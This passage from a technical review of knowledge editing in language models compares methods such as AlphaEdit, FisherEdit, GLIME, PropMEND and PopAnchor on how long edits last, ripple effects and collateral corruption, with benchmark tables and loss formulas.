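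AlphaEdit was designed to protect old facts by projecting edits away from the directions those facts use, and Ren and colleagues suggest that this could explain its weak correlations. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, tested that explanation on Llama 3 8B and found that turning the projection off hardly changed the scores. Only a few dozen directions were used heavily enough for AlphaEdit to block them, so almost all the others stayed open to edits.

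AlphaEdit also penalizes large weight changes, and this penalty mattered much more. When Yang and colleagues made it very weak, performance collapsed, and strengthening it largely restored the scores. Blocking more directions improved locality but made the edits succeed less often.

Ren and colleagues' own results for Llama-3.1-8B point the same way. They tried AlphaEdit with two penalty strengths:

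| Penalty strength | Reliability, single edits | Reliability, whole dataset in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6% | 37.2% |
| 10 | 65.0% | 66.7% |

A stronger penalty makes each edit less effective but allows the model to withstand more edits. The total size of the accumulated changes therefore seems to explain much of the damage. This is compatible with Ren and colleagues' theory, because smaller changes also make R_k smaller in every direction.

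### What remains after a long series of edits

After editing Llama-3.1-8B with the whole ZsRE dataset, more than 1,000 facts, Ren and colleagues recorded these scores:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| RECT | 5.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
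| WISE | 2.8% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 2.4% |
| ROME, MEMIT and MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AlphaEdit's locality was 8.4%, compared with 14.3% for the unedited model. The unedited model's score is low because this test, too, compares answers with the dataset's, which that model rarely gave. AlphaEdit's edits reduced the number of right answers by about two-fifths, which is serious but far from total. Its portability of 8.6% was more than twice the unedited model's, but the edited model still failed to apply the new facts more than 90% of the time. SCR, a retrieval method that leaves the weights unchanged, reached 46.4% portability.

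A stricter test measured how many of the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed identical, word for word, after editing. Only 1.3% did after the full series of AlphaEdit edits. An answer fails this test if a single word changes, even when its meaning stays the same.

AlphaEdit did much worse on a set of false facts about popular Wikidata entities. Its reliability was 30.5%, and locality fell from 30.2% in the unedited model to 1.3%. On Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, its scores were close to zero after a series of edits, even when Ren and colleagues used the original code and tried both penalty strengths. The problem persisted in larger models. On Qwen3-14B, ROME's reliability was 68.5% for single edits and 0.1% after the full series. AlphaEdit's final reliability on Llama-2-13B was 28.1%.

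Updates with several triples were also difficult. Ren and colleagues used a dataset of invented events, such as someone founding a company and appointing its chief executive, and had GPT-4o split each event into triples for the weight editors. After AlphaEdit wrote these triples into Llama-3.1-8B one by one, portability rose from 7.1% to 14.2%, but locality fell from 56.7% to 20.0%. A clinical recommendation that needs several triples to record its conditions could pose a similar problem.

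### Models that reason before answering

Ren and colleagues also edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They measured its average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 53.9% | 53.1% |
| ROME | 50.7% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The unedited model scored 53.5%, so AlphaEdit barely harmed its mathematical ability. But AlphaEdit's reliability on this model was only 46% after 100 edits on ZsRE, and no better for single edits (43%).

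Reasoning can undo an edit even after the model has begun with the edited answer. One edit was meant to make the model name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model began with "Dagobert?", then dropped that answer, described Eteocles as a Frankish king, and answered "Clovis I", which is neither the new answer nor the original one, Oedipus. Another edit was meant to place the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The model wrongly described Hornax as the Latin name for Hercules, then answered "Hercules".

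Both new facts were false, and a true correction might hold up better in a reasoning model. Still, an edit that changes only the first words of an answer gives little protection when the model then reasons from its older knowledge.

### How an edit fades

A single score at the end of a series doesn't show how long each edit lasted. *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured an edit's age by the number of edits made after it. The researchers made 500 edits in a row to each model and retested all earlier ones after every tenth edit. Their simpler test used questions about invented people with one property each, such as how old Donald Rodriguez is.

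They define an edit's half-life as the number of later edits it takes for average recall to fall to half its starting level. If recall starts at 98%, the half-life is the age at which it reaches 49%. These are the results for AlphaEdit:

| Model | Recall of newest edits | Recall of earlier edits | Half-life in edits | Change when rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56% | 27.5% | 39 | −5 points |
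| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 73.3% | 236 | −16 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 88.5% | 452 | −56 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 100% | 97.9% | Over 500 | −93 points |

The half-life on Llama 3.1 was six times as long as on Llama 3, although the two models are closely related. For comparison, Thede and colleagues collected half a million changes made to Wikidata over about six months. At that rate, 236 edits would accumulate in roughly two hours.

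DeepSeek-R1 had the best recall of the models but lost almost all of it when the questions were rephrased. AlphaEdit had preserved the link between one wording and one answer, which is much less useful than storing the fact itself. The recall figures for the newest edits are less precise than the others because they come from only 50 edits per model.

The other methods did badly on this test. After MEMIT's edits, both Llama models recalled nothing, and only about 0.1% of their output was real words. UltraEdit's recall of the newest edits was between 6% and 12%.

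Gu and colleagues built a second test from a knowledge graph of a simulated social network, with 56,095 nodes and 96,082 links. Its multiple-choice questions often combined several links, such as asking which user had followed one account and shared a post about a given subject. UltraEdit did far better on this test, scoring 74% to 92% on the newest edits and 51% to 76% on earlier ones. For some combinations of method and model, recall was higher for older edits.

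Gu and colleagues suggest that connected facts give the model more than one way to reach an answer. The four-option format may also raise scores, since a model can get 25% by guessing. WISE's 26% to 42% on this test may be mostly guesswork. Scores for the unedited models would make it easier to tell how much each method added.

### Protecting the most important weights

FisherEdit, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, replaces AlphaEdit's projection with a penalty on changes to important weights. It looks for the weight change Δ that minimizes

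‖ΔK₁ − E‖² + ‖ΔK_p‖² + λ Σ F_ij Δ_ij²

K₁ and K_p hold the keys of the new and earlier edits, and E contains the changes in output that the new facts require. The first term implements the new edits, and the second preserves the earlier ones. The third term is a penalty like EWC's, where F_ij is the importance of each weight and λ sets the penalty's overall strength.

EWC uses gradient descent, whereas FisherEdit solves an equation for each row of the matrix. FisherEdit estimates the importance of the weights once, before any edits, from the model's gradients on 1,000 general-knowledge exam questions.

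Yang and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, FisherEdit and a version of FisherEdit that treats all weights as equally important:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 90.2% | 73.3% |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 99.9% | 91.0% | 72.2% |
| FisherEdit | 99.9% | 90.9% | 75.7% |

An equal penalty without projection did about as well as AlphaEdit, which supports the finding that AlphaEdit's success comes mainly from its penalty. Weighting the penalty by importance added 3.5 points of locality. These figures seem to use CounterFact's lenient scoring, so they are weak evidence of how often the edited model would write the right answer.

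FisherEdit also did little harm to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. But when Olmo 3 7B was edited with another dataset, FisherEdit's locality was only 42%, compared with 33% for AlphaEdit.

The calculation may not suit a much longer series of edits. The compute it needs can grow as fast as the cube of the number of edits made so far, and the shortcut that makes it practical depends on that number being much smaller than the width of the layer.

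### Practising ordinary answers between edits

GLIME, introduced in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, uses gradient descent with three safeguards. It replays a few earlier edits alongside each new one. It removes any part of the gradient that lies in directions important to earlier edits, much as orthogonal gradient descent does. It also continually trains the model to answer ordinary prompts unrelated to the edits.

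Each of those prompts comes with a better answer and a worse one. If the model gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋, the extra loss is

−ln( p₊ / (p₊ + p₋) )

The loss falls from 0.69 when the two answers are equally likely to 0.29 when the better one is three times as likely. Training therefore keeps moving the model back towards good general answers as the edits move it away from them.

The GLIME team applied 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time, and tested the model without teacher forcing:

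| Test | AlphaEdit | GLIME | GLIME without preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 60.4% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| Generalization | 51.4% | 80.0% | 74.5% |
| Locality | 20.9% | 37.9% | 18.7% |
| Portability, multiple-choice | 43.4% | 63.3% | 1.4% |
| Portability, chained facts | 7.9% | 18.4% | 11.2% |

Removing preference training barely changed whether the model could produce the new answer, but it greatly reduced the model's ability to use that answer. Without this training, the multiple-choice score was 1.4%, far below chance, so the model may have stopped following the question format. Removing replay instead reduced reliability to 65.7%.

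GLIME's advantage was smaller on ZsRE. Its reliability was 67.0%, compared with 53.8% for AlphaEdit, but its locality was lower (13.3% against 18.7%). With Qwen2.5 7B, GLIME's reliability on ZsRE was only 41.7%. GLIME also did not fully preserve general skills. Llama's score on an instruction-following test fell from 53.2% to 48.6%, about the same as with AlphaEdit.

### Tests by other teams

AlphaEdit has had the most outside testing of these remedies. It clearly outlasted ROME and MEMIT in tests by Ren and colleagues, and MEMIT in tests by Gu and colleagues, but its results depended heavily on the model, the dataset and the strength of the penalty. In the longest of these outside tests, 5,000 edits in the GLIME paper, AlphaEdit's performance dropped sharply after about 3,000. Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, but AlphaEdit still failed on Llama 2 and Mistral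 when run with its original code.

The evidence for FisherEdit and GLIME comes from their developers, who published it in autumn 2026. FisherEdit's tests stopped at 1,000 edits and GLIME's at 5,000, all on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GLIME remained much more stable than AlphaEdit through 5,000 edits, but that is only about 1% of the Wikidata changes that Thede and colleagues collected. The GLIME paper notes that real use may involve much longer series of edits.

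Until other teams have tested these methods at that scale, a developer who edits a model repeatedly would need to keep a copy of the original weights and retest general skills after every batch. MEMIT's reliability fell from 71% after 500 edits to zero after 1,000, a drop that the earlier score did not predict.

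## How can one edit leave or create false facts elsewhere?

Correcting one fact in a model can go wrong in two ways, which a small family tree makes easy to see. Suppose a knowledge graph contains these triples:

- (Tom, mother, Ruth)
- (Sam, mother, Ruth)
- (Lucy, mother, Helen)
- (Tom, father, David)
- (Ruth, birthplace, York)
- (Helen, birthplace, Leeds)

An editor discovers that Tom's mother is really Helen and corrects the first triple. A model with the same correction should answer as follows:

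| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Tom's mother? | Ruth | Helen |
| Where was Tom's mother born? | York | Leeds |
| Do Tom and Lucy have the same mother? | No | Yes |
| Who is Tom's father? | David | David |
| Who is Sam's mother? | Ruth | Ruth |
| Where was Ruth born? | York | York |

If the edited model still gives York as the birthplace of Tom's mother, the edit has failed to produce a ripple effect. If the model now gives Helen as Sam's mother, the edit has caused collateral corruption. A program that searches the graph makes neither mistake, because it looks up Tom's mother first and then her birthplace.

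### Testing the consequences

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark with six tests. Here they are with examples from the family tree:

| Test | What should hold after the edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow by a rule change | Helen's children include Tom |
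| Compositionality I | The new fact combines with facts about the new object | Tom's mother was born in Leeds |
| Compositionality II | The new fact is available from another subject | If Nina is Tom's wife, her husband's mother is Helen |
| Subject aliasing | The edit holds for other names of the subject | Thomas's mother is Helen |
| Preservation | Other correct objects of the same relation stay | Gaining a sister does not cost Tom a brother |
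| Relation specificity | Unaffected facts about the subject stay | Tom's father is David |

The edits cover 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. The recent facts are real, but in the other two groups a program replaced the correct object with a false one of the same type, such as London as the capital of France. Cohen and colleagues wrote templates and logical rules for 54 relations by hand. They scored only successful edits, using questions whose original answers the model knew.

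With ROME, MEMIT and MEND, average accuracy was between 38% and 66% on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. High scores on subject aliasing raised the averages for every method. When ROME edited GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME.

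Cohen and colleagues examined 200 cases in which a ROME edit to LLaMA failed to produce the expected ripple effect. The model repeated its original answer in only 20.5% of them, wrote something like "unknown" in 45%, and gave another wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, concentrated on questions that chain two to four facts. After an edit that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, for example, a model should give a new answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. The benchmark has 9,218 chains with false edits and 1,868 with real changes to Wikidata. All of the original facts are ones that GPT-J could recall individually. These are GPT-J's results on a sample of 3,000 chains with false edits:

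| Method | Recalled every fact in the chain | Answered the chained question | Answered it with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The unedited model knew every fact but could combine them only about 40% of the time, so 40% is a fairer standard for the edited models than 100%. They still fell far short. On real changes, MEMIT answered 0.3% of chained questions correctly, while the unedited model answered 34.3% correctly on the old facts.

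When researchers applied all the sample's edits together, an edit meant for one question could change the correct answer to another. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that this had made 998 of the 3,000 answers incorrect. Zhong and colleagues released a corrected sample in September 2024. These conflicts do not affect the scores in the table, which come from separate edits for each question.

Both benchmarks started with models that are now old, but AlphaEdit and GLIME also scored poorly on chained facts with the newer Llama-3.1-8B.

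### Training an editor to spread consequences

MEND's editor practises on paraphrases, so it has no reason to learn how one fact affects another. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, changed the practice questions. Their editor takes the gradient from a sentence stating the new fact and alters it so that the updated model can answer questions about the consequences. For P such questions qᵢ with answers aᵢ, it learns by minimizing

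L = −(1/P) Σᵢ ln p_new(aᵢ | qᵢ)

plus a penalty for changing answers to unrelated questions. If the sentence says that Keir Starmer became prime minister of the UK, a practice question might ask in which year the prime minister was born. The editor also changes lower layers than MEND's does by default.

Liu and colleagues found that 31.9% of the consequence questions in their RippleEdits test set had answers that already appeared in the edit sentence, so a model could get them right by copying. They therefore scored these questions separately. The last column covers facts that should stay the same and whose answers are not in the edit sentence. The model is Llama 3.2 1B:

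| Method | Consequences, answer in the edit | Consequences, answer not in the edit | Facts that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| Full fine-tuning on the fact | 76.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| MEND, standard version | 64.5% | 8.2% | 23.6% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 35.4% |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |

Fine-tuning and MEND helped only when the model could copy the answer. PropMEND more than doubled the unedited model's score on the harder questions, matching the result of putting the fact in the prompt. But it also raised accuracy on facts that the edit should not have affected, from 27.7% to 35.4%. PropMEND was trained on 3,686 other edits from the same benchmark and probably learned patterns in the benchmark's questions. This may also explain part of its gain on questions about an edit's consequences.

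A second test controlled for this. Liu and colleagues wrote short stories linking an invented person or company to three real entities. One story says that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and a question asks for the currency of the country where he was born. They varied whether the editor had met the real entities and the relations during practice:

| Test questions | Unedited | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND | Story in the prompt |
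|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 8.0% | 64.0% | 98.5% | 63.1% |
| New entities | 6.8% | 34.7% | 42.2% | 59.4% |
| New relations | 10.5% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 58.6% |
| Both new | 9.1% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 51.9% |

The model here was Qwen2.5 1.5B. The larger version of PropMEND had an editor about 20 times the size and 30,000 practice stories instead of 4,000. It almost mastered the familiar material but did not improve where both the entities and the relations were new. The editor seems to learn how particular relations work. That would matter less for a knowledge graph with a fixed list of relations, because a developer could include all of them in the practice edits, but new entities would still be a problem. Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time and short answers, on models with at most 3 billion parameters.

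### Edits that conflict with each other

Corrections to a graph often concern related facts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested pairs of edits whose consequences overlap. In a reverse pair, one edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the next changes Jacques's spouse from Marie to someone else. After both edits, the model should no longer name Jacques as Marie's husband.

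In a composite pair, an existing fact links the two edits. For example, one edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the next changes Shakespeare's language from French to German. Because Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, the model should now answer that the play is in German. It should also still recall that *Hamlet* is one of Shakespeare's notable works.

The table shows how much of its probability a fact lost in GPT-J. For comparison, it includes pairs that edit the same subject and relation twice:

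| Method | Outdated fact, same subject and relation | Outdated fact, reverse pair | Linking fact, composite pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| MEND | 82% | 61% | 43% |
| ROME | 94% | 0% | 81% |
| MEMIT | 89% | −1% | 65% |

A good method would score high in the first two columns and low in the last. ROME and MEMIT left the outdated fact unchanged in reverse pairs. This makes sense because they attach the first edit to Marie's key and the second to Jacques's, so the second doesn't change Marie's entry. Fine-tuning removed the outdated fact but also removed the linking fact. Li and colleagues suggest using a graph's logical rules to detect conflicts.

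Li and colleagues also tested relations with several correct objects. A round edit changes one correct object to a false one and then changes it back, which should leave the model as it was. In GPT-J, MEMIT's round edits lowered the probability of 57% of the other correct objects when these were similar in meaning to the edited objects, and 72% when they were not. The figures for ROME were 67% and 79%. They call this effect knowledge distortion. Any fall in probability counts, so the percentages show how common the effect is but give little indication of how many answers would change.

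Their remedy, Multi-Label Edit, writes three correct objects at once. It cut the share of weakened objects to between 2% and 4%, but the edits' success rate fell from above 99% to 94% and 80%. The method had presumably just written some of the tested objects, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. Distortion matters in medicine, where relations often have several correct objects. An edit that adds stroke to the diseases associated with hypertension could make the model less likely to name kidney disease.

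### Several edits to one subject

Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found that edits can overwrite each other even when they don't conflict. In their example, a player changes both team and citizenship. ROME and MEMIT often lose the earlier of two such edits when they write the later one.

CounterFact averages 1.1 facts per subject, so it rarely reveals the problem. Duan and colleagues built a dataset with an average of 4.9 and tested six methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET did much worse when all the edits shared a subject than when each had its own. Fine-tuning, MEND and KN showed little difference, though their scores were generally lower to begin with. In another experiment, only the first and last edits in a series shared a subject, and the first edit's score still fell sharply.

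This happens because ROME and MEMIT compute keys without regard to the relation. Duan and colleagues found that two keys for the same subject have a cosine similarity close to 1, so they point in almost the same direction.

Suppose the keys are identical. One edit requires Wk = v₁ and the other Wk = v₂, and no matrix can satisfy both if the values differ. When ROME makes the edits in sequence, the second sets Wk to v₂, and the first survives only if v₂ happens to encode it too. When MEMIT makes them in one batch, it minimizes the sum of the squared errors

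|Wk − v₁|² + |Wk − v₂|²

and, leaving aside its protection of old facts, the minimum is at Wk = (v₁ + v₂)/2. Each edit then moves the output only part of the way. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites a later method, MEMIT-Merge, that addresses these conflicts within a batch.

The aspirin example has this problem. The five triples that keep the conditions on the 2022 advice all have the same subject, "advice A", so ROME or MEMIT would give them nearly the same key. The format that preserves the conditions in the graph is therefore poorly suited to these editing methods.

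### Errors up to five links away

RippleEdits tests facts within two links of an edit. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines more distant facts using FACTPROP, a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities, with 39 types of relation. A language model proposed the facts, and a program kept those it could verify against Wikidata. The graph includes only facts with a unique or clearly primary object, so a different answer after an update is unlikely to also be correct.

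Two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. For each update, Zhang and colleagues replaced a true object with a plausible false one, such as Lyon for the capital of France. They trained a LoRA adapter on 150 questions that taught the false fact, 400 neutral questions about distant parts of the graph and 100 questions from outside it. They then sampled up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links, kept those that the model had answered correctly before the update, and asked the same questions again. The flip rate is

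flip rate = (answers that became wrong) / (answers that were correct before)

Answers flipped at all five distances. These are the rates over all distances:

| Model | Correct answers tested | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 28,267 | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38,177 | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31,948 | 33.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40,587 | 21.3% |

Zhang and colleagues write that the smallest model was the most resistant to long-range errors, but in these pooled figures the largest model lost the smallest share of its answers.

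Confusion between similar names does not explain most of the errors. When the updated and tested entities had very similar names, 63.5% of answers flipped, but these pairs were only 0.8% of the total. Pairs whose names had little resemblance made up 90% of the total, and about 35% of their answers flipped.

### Popular facts and PopAnchor

Zhang and colleagues measure a fact's popularity by how many other facts in the graph point to its object, so a fact whose object is the United States is very popular. This count correlates moderately with how often Wikipedia mentions the object (0.41) and weakly with how often people view its page (0.26).

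In all four models, popular facts flipped more often than rare ones. This is compatible with rare facts being harder for models to learn, because the study includes only facts that the model already answered correctly. Popular facts were also more vulnerable when the update itself concerned a rare fact.

Zhang and colleagues also report that updating a popular fact damages other facts more than updating a rare one does, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a later experiment on the same model, with ten updates of each type, updates to rare facts flipped 85.1% of answers, while updates to popular facts flipped 80.5%. Updates to rare facts also did more damage at distances of three, four and five links.

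PopAnchor is a remedy based on these findings. During training, it holds the model's answers to a set of popular questions, called anchors, close to the original ones:

L = L_update + λ Σ KL(P_original(· | x) ‖ P_updated(· | x))

The sum covers the anchor questions x, and λ is 0.1. The method resembles replay, but it preserves the model's own answers instead of training on stored correct ones. The anchors come from parts of the graph unconnected to the update. With 100 anchors, Qwen3.5-9B had these flip rates:

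| Anchors | One link away | Five links away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| Random | 82.0% | 71.9% | 74.7% |
| Rare | 92.5% | 65.2% | 71.6% |
| Popular | 81.1% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Popular anchors worked best, but more than two-thirds of the answers still flipped. Rare anchors also did better on average than random ones, which is hard to explain if anchors are useful because they are popular.

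Zhang and colleagues then made 100 updates at once from each of two public benchmarks. None of the test facts shared an entity with the updates or the anchors:

| Updates and model | No anchors | Random anchors | Popular anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9% | 76.4% | 72.1% |
| CounterFact, Gemma 4 31B | 76.5% | 68.5% | 55.7% |
| MQuAKE, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7% | 48.3% | 41.4% |
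| MQuAKE, Gemma 4 31B | 9.3% | 35.1% | 6.2% |

PopAnchor had the lowest flip rate each time. In the last row, though, random anchors nearly quadrupled the flip rate, even though they should hold the model closer to its original behaviour. If results can vary that much for reasons unrelated to popularity, repeated runs are needed to confirm that popular anchors work better than random ones.

### Would any fine-tuning do the same damage?

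Answers changed after training, but the flip rates don't show that the false fact caused the change. Each adapter also trained on 500 other questions, and training on almost anything can make a model forget. To separate the effect of the false fact from ordinary forgetting, researchers would need to train a model on those 500 questions alone and measure its flip rate on the same test facts. They could also train the model on a fact it already knows, with 150 questions about Paris instead of Lyon. Zhang and colleagues report neither experiment. They describe a check on 50 unrelated questions, meant to rule out general damage, but give no scores for it.

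Other results in the paper suggest general damage. Without anchors, the flip rate fell only from 79.6% at two links to 74.6% at five, whereas errors that spread along the graph's links should become much rarer with distance. In the CounterFact test, Qwen3.5-9B lost 89.9% of its answers about entities that did not appear in the updates. Some flips may also occur because the model has learned to repeat its new answer everywhere, as earlier work on fine-tuning found. Counting how many of the wrong answers were "Lyon" would show how often this happened.

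General damage alone does not explain why popular facts were damaged more. But popular objects are often countries or languages, so popular and rare facts may also differ in their relations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the relation could contribute and call for tests that control for it. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) instead proposes that side effects come mainly from correlations inside the model, which can differ from the connections people see between facts.

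The injected facts were also deliberately false. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" contradicts an answer the model gives confidently, and such conflicts tend to make forgetting worse. A model that has learned that Lyon is the capital of France should also no longer name France when asked which country has Paris as its capital. If FACTPROP contains that question, this correct ripple effect would count as an error. The flip rates are therefore a reason for caution about LoRA updates, but a poor estimate of what a month of true corrections would do. Researchers could estimate that by repeating the experiment with facts that changed after the model was trained.

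### What should an edit change?

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody knows which answers an edit should change, although the tests described so far assume that someone does. Editing a model resembles belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational person should respond to new information, and philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

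New information is often compatible with several possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else, so the edit doesn't determine what probability the model should give to "American" when asked about Obama's nationality. More ordinary edits have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, the edit wouldn't determine which new address the model should give.

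The right conclusion also depends on what other information the model has learned. The family tree doesn't record who Sam's father is. Before the correction, Tom and Sam had the same mother. Afterwards, they are half-brothers if David is also Sam's father, and perhaps unrelated if he isn't. Two models that have learned different information about David could reasonably give different answers, so a test that accepts only one answer would wrongly mark the other as incorrect.

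An edit normally comes without its source or evidence, which makes its consequences harder to work out. For example, a triple stating that people over 60 should not start daily aspirin leaves out whether the reason is less benefit from the drug, more bleeding, or both, which a doctor would learn by reading the task force's report.

Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs that anyone can edit. A model trained on text by millions of people might imitate different people in different contexts, and an edit might affect only some of those imitations. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict the next word in a fixed collection of text and never trains it to revise beliefs, so there is little reason to expect a few more steps of the same training to revise them rationally.

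PropMEND partly addresses this last point because its editor is trained to revise facts. It succeeded with familiar relations, which suggests that an editor can learn some rules of revision, but its poor results when both entities and relations were new suggest that it has not learned a general method.

Hase and colleagues offer their own reply to the problem of undefined answers, which is to test models in an artificial world where the right probabilities are known. They generated text from about 100,000 Wikidata facts, with some properties depending on others, and trained a small transformer on it from scratch. A Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by fixed rules, supplied the correct answer after each edit. For an occupation that depends on where someone studied, the rule is

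p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) · p(school)

where the sum covers all possible schools. Suppose 70% of the people from school A become architects and 5% of those from school B. If the model is 95% sure that Grace went to A and otherwise thinks it was B, the probability that she is an architect is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 67%. After an edit that reverses those odds, it should fall to about 8%.

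Hase and colleagues used LoRA to edit facts in a transformer, and it learned the edited facts perfectly. When an edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model gave the right answer 1% of the time. They accept that larger models might do better, since this one had only 83 million parameters and was poor at logic even before editing. They also had to decide which properties depend on which, and people often disagree about that in the real world.

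A more practical reply is that many consequences in a knowledge graph are certain. If Tom's mother is Helen, then Tom is Helen's child, regardless of what else the model has learned. RippleEdits mostly tests consequences of this kind, and the argument does not excuse errors on them. The argument is also weaker against tests for collateral corruption. Reasonable people might disagree about Tom and Sam, but none of them would change Ruth's birthplace. Many other cases are uncertain, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a program could decide which triples an edit should affect.

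Yuval Pinter and Michael Elhadad argued in 2023 that developers should not treat language models as editable stores of knowledge, and recommended work on alternatives such as updating the documents that a retrieval system searches. Hase and colleagues disagree because they think people need to be able to control what a model believes. For clinical facts, a developer can avoid some of the uncertainty by asking experts what follows from a new recommendation and adding each consequence as a triple. But ROME and MEMIT would then have to write several facts about the same subject, and they overwrite their own edits when they do this.

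## Can the knowledge graph itself prevent bad edits?

Anyone correcting a fact in a knowledge graph can follow its links to other facts that depend on it. Several research groups have built systems that use these links when updating a language model. The systems improve some scores, but they all rely on the graph being correct.

### GLAME: adding related facts to the edit

If an edit moves LeBron James from the Miami Heat to the Los Angeles Lakers, the model should also stop placing his work in Miami. ROME writes only the first fact. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing*, introduced GLAME, which adds information from a graph to the value that ROME stores. It works in four steps:

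1. A program finds the new object (the Lakers) in an external graph and collects facts about it, such as the team's city. This gives chains that run from LeBron James through the Lakers to Los Angeles.
2. The program feeds the name of each entity and relation into the language model and records a vector from an early layer.
3. A small graph neural network combines the vectors. Each of its layers replaces the subject's vector z_s with g(Σ W₁(z_o + z_r) + W₂z_s), where the sum covers each neighbour o and the relation r that leads to it. The function g turns negative numbers into zero.
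4. The program adds the final z_s to the feed-forward layer's original output, which gives the new value v*. Gradient descent adjusts W₁ and W₂ until v* makes the model name the Lakers, and ROME's formula then writes v* into the weights.

The researchers measured portability with questions that need one more fact, such as which food is associated with the city a person comes from:

| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
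|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| ROME | 21.4% | 29.7% |
| ROME, with the chains as extra edits | 5.2% | 13.7% |
| GLAME without the graph's structure | 21.7% | 30.5% |
| GLAME | 24.0% | 33.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report relative gains of about 11% over the best earlier method, which are absolute gains of 2.5 and 3.3 percentage points. Writing the chains as extra ROME edits did far worse and lowered GPT-J's reliability from 100% to 69%, as one would expect if edits to the same subject overwrite each other.

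GLAME's gain may be small because it trains the model only to name the new object, not to answer where LeBron James works. The chains also start from the new object, so they leave out old facts about him that depended on Miami. GLAME was tested only on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both now very old.

### OneEdit: checking for conflicts and undoing edits

Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *OneEdit*, built a system that updates a graph and a model together. A small language model first turns a request, such as "Change the President of the USA to Biden", into a triple. A program then looks up the subject and relation in the graph:

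- If the graph already has the same triple, nothing changes.
- If it has no object for that subject and relation, the program adds the triple and edits the model.
- If it has a different object, the program deletes the old triple, undoes the old edit, and makes the new one.

OneEdit can undo an edit because it saves the weight change θ that each edit made, and subtracts it when needed. Zhang and colleagues write that this removes the old edit perfectly, but that is true only if no other edits came afterwards. Suppose ROME made edit 1 and then edit 2, choosing θ₂ so that the second fact's key k₂ returns the right value:

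(W + θ₁ + θ₂)k₂ = v₂

Subtracting the first edit, θ₁, leaves (W + θ₂)k₂ = v₂ − θ₁k₂. The output for the second fact is then off by θ₁k₂, which is zero only if the first edit did not change the output for k₂. Undoing an early edit in a long series could therefore disturb many later ones.

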